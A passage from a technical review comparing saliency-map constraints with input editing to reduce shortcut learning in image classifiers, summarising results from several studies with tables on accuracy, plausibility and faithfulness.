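The penalty with no annotation could be the one Shrestha and colleagues used, or the loss of Ross and colleagues with every feature marked as irrelevant. To compare it fairly with the human-mask penalty, each penalty needs its own search for the best weight, with the same number of attempts and the same validation data, because the same weight can have very different effects on different losses.

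The test data also matter. On VQA-CP, a model can gain many points just by relying less on common answers, so all these controls have an easy way to improve their scores. A test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers would remove much of this advantage, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, whether that answer was "yes" or "no".

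## Is it better to guide the map or to change the training inputs?

Researchers can also use an annotation mask without computing a saliency map. They can erase or replace the background of a training image, keep the label, and train the network on both the original and the edited copy. In direct comparisons, editing the inputs has often reduced networks' reliance on shortcuts more than constraining the map has, while constraining the map has improved the maps more. But editing works only if it removes the shortcut and keeps the evidence for the label. Several of the best results come from combining the two approaches.

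### Four losses from one mask

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel compare the two approaches using four losses from VisFIS, a method Ying and colleagues developed for visual question answering. The sufficiency and uncertainty losses change the input, while the invariance and alignment losses constrain the map.

| Loss | What the network receives | What the loss rewards |
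| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | The object on a plain background | The correct label |
| Uncertainty | The image with the object covered | Equal probabilities for all classes |
| Invariance | The original image | A map with low scores outside the object |
| Alignment | The original image | A map that matches the mask |

For invariance and alignment, Dembinsky and colleagues scale the absolute values of the input gradient to add up to 1. The invariance loss is the share of the resulting map that lies outside the object. Because of the scaling, a network can't lower this loss by shrinking all its gradients equally, as it can with the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

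Ying and colleagues had also tested each loss separately on their computer-generated scenes. The table shows accuracy after the distribution of answers changed. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's map and the annotations.

| Loss added to ordinary training | Accuracy | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Sufficiency with randomly chosen regions | 39.1% | 0.17 |
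| Uncertainty | 38.3% | 0.09 |
| Invariance | 38.9% | 0.29 |
| Alignment | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 43.8% | 0.23 |

Alignment was the best single loss here, slightly ahead of sufficiency. This may be because the shortcut in this task lies partly in the wording of the question, and hiding parts of the picture doesn't remove it. Showing the model randomly chosen regions, which requires no annotations, gained 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 for sufficiency.

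Ying and colleagues also examined when a plausible map goes with a correct answer. Across whole models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14. They then sorted 4 million individual predictions by the faithfulness of their maps, which they measured by keeping or removing the highest-scoring regions and checking the model's confidence. Among the most faithful maps, the prediction was right about 90% of the time when the map was highly plausible and about 12.5% when it was highly implausible. Among the least faithful maps, plausibility made almost no difference.

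One proposed explanation is that annotations improve accuracy by making faithful maps more plausible. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, since an easy question could produce both a plausible map and a correct answer. The full method was 7 points more accurate than the ordinary model, but its maps were less plausible on average. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from something other than more plausible maps.

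### A benchmark with three kinds of shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues pasted small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10, varying the size, angle and position of the clothing. The network has to name the item of clothing. They then added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the top left corner
- a background photograph from a class linked to the item, so that shirts, for instance, might usually appear on pictures of ships
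- a colour cast, which tints the whole image

The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, depending on the version of the dataset. With ten classes, a random shortcut would match in 10%. Each version had 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000 images, one with the same link between shortcut and label as in training and one with random shortcuts. Another version had no shortcut.

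The researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tried five weights for each loss, with five random seeds per weight. The two networks led to similar conclusions about accuracy, reliance and plausibility, although the transformer had less room for improvement.

### Accuracy when the shortcut stops working

On the test images with random shortcuts, training on edited inputs raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for the losses that constrain the map. Nearly all the benefit of editing came from sufficiency, while uncertainty rarely helped. Sufficiency helped most with the coloured squares and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, because isolating the clothing removes both.

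No loss made a noticeable difference on the version without a shortcut. If sufficiency worked only by giving the network more varied images, we would expect it to help there too. On test images where the shortcut still worked, the more robust networks often lost accuracy. Using all four losses together did not reliably combine their benefits, but the researchers chose the four weights separately and did not search for the best combination.

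This kind of editing doesn't remove a colour cast, because the tint is on the clothing as well as the background. If 95% of shirts in the training data have a red tint, then 95% of the cut-out shirts are still red, and a network can keep using the colour. Training the network to be uncertain when there is no clothing does penalise it for guessing "shirt" from a red background alone, but it could satisfy that loss and still use the tint whenever clothing is present. Constraining the map has the same weakness here as with the coloured digits, because shape and colour share the same pixels.

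These gains may be somewhat inflated. Dembinsky and colleagues chose each weight by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, then reported accuracy on those same images. If the five weights had no real effect and their measured accuracies had a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five would still average about 1.2 points above the true value. Averaging over many datasets would not remove this bias, because the researchers chose a new weight for each one. The 1.6-point gain is therefore weaker evidence of a real effect than the 4.8-point gain.

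Practitioners usually have no such images to choose with. Measuring which evidence a model uses may not solve the problem either. Ying and colleagues tried to predict their models' accuracy after the change in answers. Accuracy on ordinary test data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy after the change, and adding their measures of whether a model used the right regions lowered the correlation to 0.852.

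### Which evidence the networks used

To measure reliance directly, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each network on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut. Their score is

accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

For example, a network that gets 70% of the clothing images and 40% of the shortcut images right scores 30 points. Ordinary networks trained with coloured squares did better on the squares alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square matched the label in only half of the training images.

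The sufficiency loss shifted models towards the clothing most reliably, again mostly for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. The invariance and alignment losses had smaller and less consistent effects, and no loss had a reliable effect for colour casts. The uncertainty loss sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but it often lowered accuracy on the clothing too.

This test somewhat favours sufficiency. The clothing-only images show the clothing on the dataset's average colour, as the sufficiency loss does in training, so a network could improve on them just by getting used to plain backgrounds. The fall in accuracy on images with only the shortcut is better evidence, because sufficiency does not train on those images. The higher accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is also better evidence.

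### Where the maps pointed

Constraining the map improved plausibility most. The invariance and alignment losses raised the share of the map inside the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. The sufficiency loss had a smaller effect on the maps, although it changed behaviour most.

The gains also depended on the saliency method. They were clearest for the input gradient, which the training losses used, and for the related methods SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP.

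A likely reason is that these three methods make large changes to the image, while a penalty on the input gradient controls only the response to tiny changes. In the benchmark, occlusion replaces patches of 12 × 12 pixels, and LIME and SHAP switch whole segments on and off. LIME and SHAP also give every pixel in a segment the same score, so if a segment covers part of the clothing and part of the background, the map can't separate the two.

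Friedrich and colleagues used digits with a coloured square in the corner. Like Ferreira and colleagues with their text classifier, they checked maps that were not used in training. The last three columns of the table show how strongly each map highlighted the square, and lower scores are better.

| Training | Test accuracy | Gradient map | Grad-CAM | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
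| Penalty on the gradient map | 98.8% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Extra examples with the square altered | 98.9% | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Each penalty improved its own map the most, but the other maps improved too. The penalty on the gradient map also restored accuracy to 98.8%, matching a network trained without squares, yet LIME still highlighted the square about half as strongly as before. A partial change in a map therefore does not prove that the network still depends heavily on a shortcut, because the map itself may be wrong. Training on the extra examples lowered all three scores even though the loss included no map, which suggests that the maps improved because the network's behaviour had changed.

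### Faithfulness followed neither

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting pixels in steps and checking whether the network kept its original prediction:

Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Mᵢ is 1 if the prediction survives i steps of deleting the highest-scoring pixels first, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first. The last factor gives early steps more weight. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. If the prediction survives one step when the highest-scoring pixels are deleted first and three steps when the lowest-scoring are deleted first, the score is 0.42 + 0.13 = 0.55.

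The faithfulness score did not track accuracy or plausibility. Invariance and alignment improved it for some gradient-based maps of the ResNet-18, but not consistently, and sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, sufficiency made the ResNet-18 more accurate on random backgrounds and more reliant on the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six saliency methods.

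This score can fall without the maps becoming worse descriptions of the network. If a network relies on one small square, deleting the square changes the prediction at once, so a map that highlights it gets a high score. A network that uses the whole item of clothing may keep its prediction for several steps, whichever pixels are deleted first. In the four-step example, a prediction that survives three steps in both orders gives a score of 0, even if the map ranks the pixels correctly. Sufficiency also trains the network on images with large uniform areas, which may make it more tolerant of deletion. However, the researchers reached similar conclusions when they added noise instead of replacing pixels with the average colour, so familiarity with uniform areas is unlikely to be the full explanation.

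In one case, training with all four losses together improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility but lowered faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest another explanation for this, which is that training moved the maps further towards the clothing than it moved the network's behaviour, so the maps no longer showed the network's remaining reliance on the square.

### Editing photographs

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, had already compared the two approaches on photographs. They made two kinds of edited image. In a counterfactual image, they removed the object, filled the gap, and trained the network not to give the original label:

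−log(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability of that label. In a factual image, they kept the object and the label but changed the background. They filled the gaps with grey, noise, shuffled pixels, tiles of background, or the output of a generative model that paints in missing regions. For factual images they also tried small changes designed to mislead the network.

They tested the networks on three image collections. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, and in its hardest test every object appears on a background from another class. Waterbirds places cut-out birds on land or water, and the test below reverses the usual pairing. The third collection comes from wildlife cameras, and the test uses cameras at new locations. The table shows the best result for each kind of edit alone, followed by the combinations the researchers tried.

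| Training | ImageNet-9, accuracy | Waterbirds, accuracy | Wildlife cameras, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47.5% | 76.1% | 0.702 |
| Penalty on the saliency map | 48.5% | 77.6% | 0.722 |
| Object removed | 50.0% | 85.6% | 0.708 |
| Background changed | 53.3% | 80.7% | 0.719 |
| Both edits | 54.2% | 89.6% | 0.723 |
| Both edits and the penalty | 55.5% | 90.6% | 0.732 |

Editing did much better than the penalty on the two datasets whose test images were themselves composites of objects and backgrounds. On the wildlife camera images, the only test with a real change of location, the penalty did as well as either edit alone. Combining the penalty with images in which background tiles replaced the animal gave the highest AUC there, 0.740. The differences between methods were about as large as the variation between the three runs.

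The penalty may have been weaker than necessary. Chang and colleagues penalised the gradient of the correct class's logit because, in their tests, the original loss of Ross and colleagues did not work well. A network can reduce that penalty without changing its predictions, as with GradMask's simpler version.

They also found that map placement predicted accuracy poorly. Across all the networks they trained, it explained 40% of the variation in accuracy on the mismatched ImageNet-9 images, 8% on the reversed Waterbirds and 16% at the new camera locations. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty produced the best-placed maps but lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 72.4%. Removing the bird with the generative model raised accuracy to 85.6% without improving map placement.

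Accuracy depended heavily on what replaced the object. Tiles of background lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9 from 47.5% to 45.9% but raised it on Waterbirds to 81.6%. Random noise lowered accuracy on Waterbirds to 73.2%. An edit can also leave new clues. Chang and colleagues removed a rectangle around each object because an exact cut-out would have left the object's shape visible.

### Changing the marked pixels

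Another option is to keep the background but require the network to give the right answer when it changes. Heo and colleagues add this term to the ordinary loss:

α · max ℓ(f(x + m·ε), y)

Here ℓ is the prediction error, m is 1 for pixels marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and ε is a change of at most κ per pixel. Taking the maximum makes training focus on the most harmful change. Finding that change exactly is too hard for a large network, so they tried three approximations: averaging over random noise, following the gradient to search for a harmful change, and calculating a guaranteed upper limit on the harm.

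For Gaussian processes with two features, this approach provably limits how much a shortcut can affect the output. Unlike the input-gradient penalty, it does so without requiring the whole function to be very smooth. The limit is tight only if training achieves a low error across the range of shortcut values.

That is difficult when the shortcut covers many pixels. Heo and colleagues give an example in which D irrelevant features all equal the label, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. Training with random noise gives the relevant feature a weight of

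K/(K + D)

If K = 10, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.10 with 90. When a model averages 90 separate features, the noise added to them largely cancels out, so the average remains a reliable shortcut.

A gradient penalty acts on every marked pixel at once, so the two approaches complement each other. The table gives accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, which is a digit, one of the two classes of leaf, or a kind of skin image, depending on the dataset.

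| Training | Digits with a coloured half | Sugar beet leaves | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Random noise on marked pixels | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for harmful changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

On the digits, where half of every image was a shortcut, the combination was far better than either method alone. On the leaves, the search did slightly better without the penalty. On skin images, the combination avoided some of the harm done by the gradient penalty alone. Its average accuracy on benign and malignant lesions without patches was 70%, slightly higher than with ordinary training, whereas the gradient penalty alone had lowered it. But the combination recognised only 70.4% of malignant lesions, still fewer than ordinary training.

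In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), networks trained with noise outside the object overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on clean images. Leaving the noise out of some randomly chosen batches gave a better balance.

### Penalising the gradient over a wider area

Two of Heo's co-authors later returned to map constraints. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that the weakness of the usual penalty is that it checks the gradient only at the training images. Their loss penalises the largest gradient on the marked features anywhere in a neighbourhood of each image:

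λ · max ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖, with ‖ξ‖ < ε

In the earlier example, the model's gradient on a patch was 60x(1 − x), where x is 0 without the patch and 1 with it. The ordinary penalty is zero at both values. If the neighbourhood extends to x = 0.1, the largest gradient is 60 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.4, so the new penalty detects the model's reliance on the patch.

The maximum is again too hard to compute exactly, so Ghitu and colleagues estimate it by random sampling, by a gradient search, or by calculating an upper limit. Their formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the original image, not how large it is. A linear model's gradient never moves, however much the model relies on the shortcut, so this part of the loss would need the ordinary penalty alongside it.

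Ghitu and colleagues report 94.7% accuracy on the worst digit with the calculated limit, compared with 88.1% for Heo and colleagues' combination of a calculated limit and a gradient penalty. Accuracy was 82.3% against 76.0% for leaves, and 71.5% against 70.9% for skin lesions, where the difference is well within the variation between runs. They found that masks for 20% of the training examples were enough. For the larger ImageNet network and the language model, they used the approximate versions and give no results for the calculated limit.

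These results weaken the case for always preferring edited inputs. The method evaluates gradients at altered images without assuming that those images should keep the same label. The results also show that some of the poor performance of map constraints may come from checking the map at too few points.

### Edits guided by the model's own map

Some recent work uses a saliency map, without any human mask, to decide which parts of an image to edit. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) want a network to recognise a swan from its wings if its neck is hidden. Their method searches for a small set of regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards another class. It then replaces those regions with a mixture of blurred and averaged colours, keeps the label, and adds the edited image to the training data.

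CLIP, a pretrained network with only a new final layer trained on ImageNet, gained the most. Its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ordinary photographs and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions. A ResNet-101 gained only 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and nothing on ordinary photographs. Training took about 1.5 times as long as usual.

Most of CLIP's gain on ImageNet-R depended on how the researchers filled the regions. Choosing regions with Grad-CAM gave 31.7%, and using their own search gave 34.8%. Adding the mixture of fillings raised the 34.8% to 49.7%. They didn't report a test that filled randomly chosen regions the same way, so it's unclear how much the map contributed to the final result.

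The method also can't distinguish a shortcut from good evidence. If the network relies on a swan's neck, hiding the neck may teach it to use the wings, but it may also teach it to use the water. Chen and colleagues discard any edited image that the network no longer classifies correctly, to make sure the label still fits. This would also discard images whose correct prediction depended entirely on a shortcut, and a correction would be most useful for those images.

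### When to constrain the map

A map constraint is most useful when nobody can edit the images well. It leaves each image unchanged, so there is no gap to fill and no artificial background for the network to learn from. It also keeps the surroundings as context, which may matter when they contain legitimate evidence. For example, ActDiff and masked training sharply lowered accuracy on some chest X-rays when there was no shortcut to remove, while the gradient penalties did little harm.

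Guiding the map may also need fewer and less complete annotations than changing the inputs. On the digits with coloured squares, Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks were enough for the gradient penalty, while adding altered examples required considerably more. When the masks covered only part of each square, the penalty still raised accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 points with complete masks. The gain from altered examples fell from 20.0 points to 6.7, because the altered images still contained part of the shortcut. A network could have satisfied the penalty by relying on the unmarked part of the square, but most of its reliance on the square evidently disappeared.

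Map constraints have a smaller advantage when the shortcut covers the whole image. With colour casts, invariance and alignment came closer to sufficiency than they did with squares, mainly because sufficiency helped less. If colour is known to be the shortcut, a different edit is more promising. Chang and colleagues suggest giving objects random colours while keeping their labels, and adding images that have the misleading colour but no object. This would directly break the link between colour and label, which neither cutting out the object nor moving the map onto it can do.
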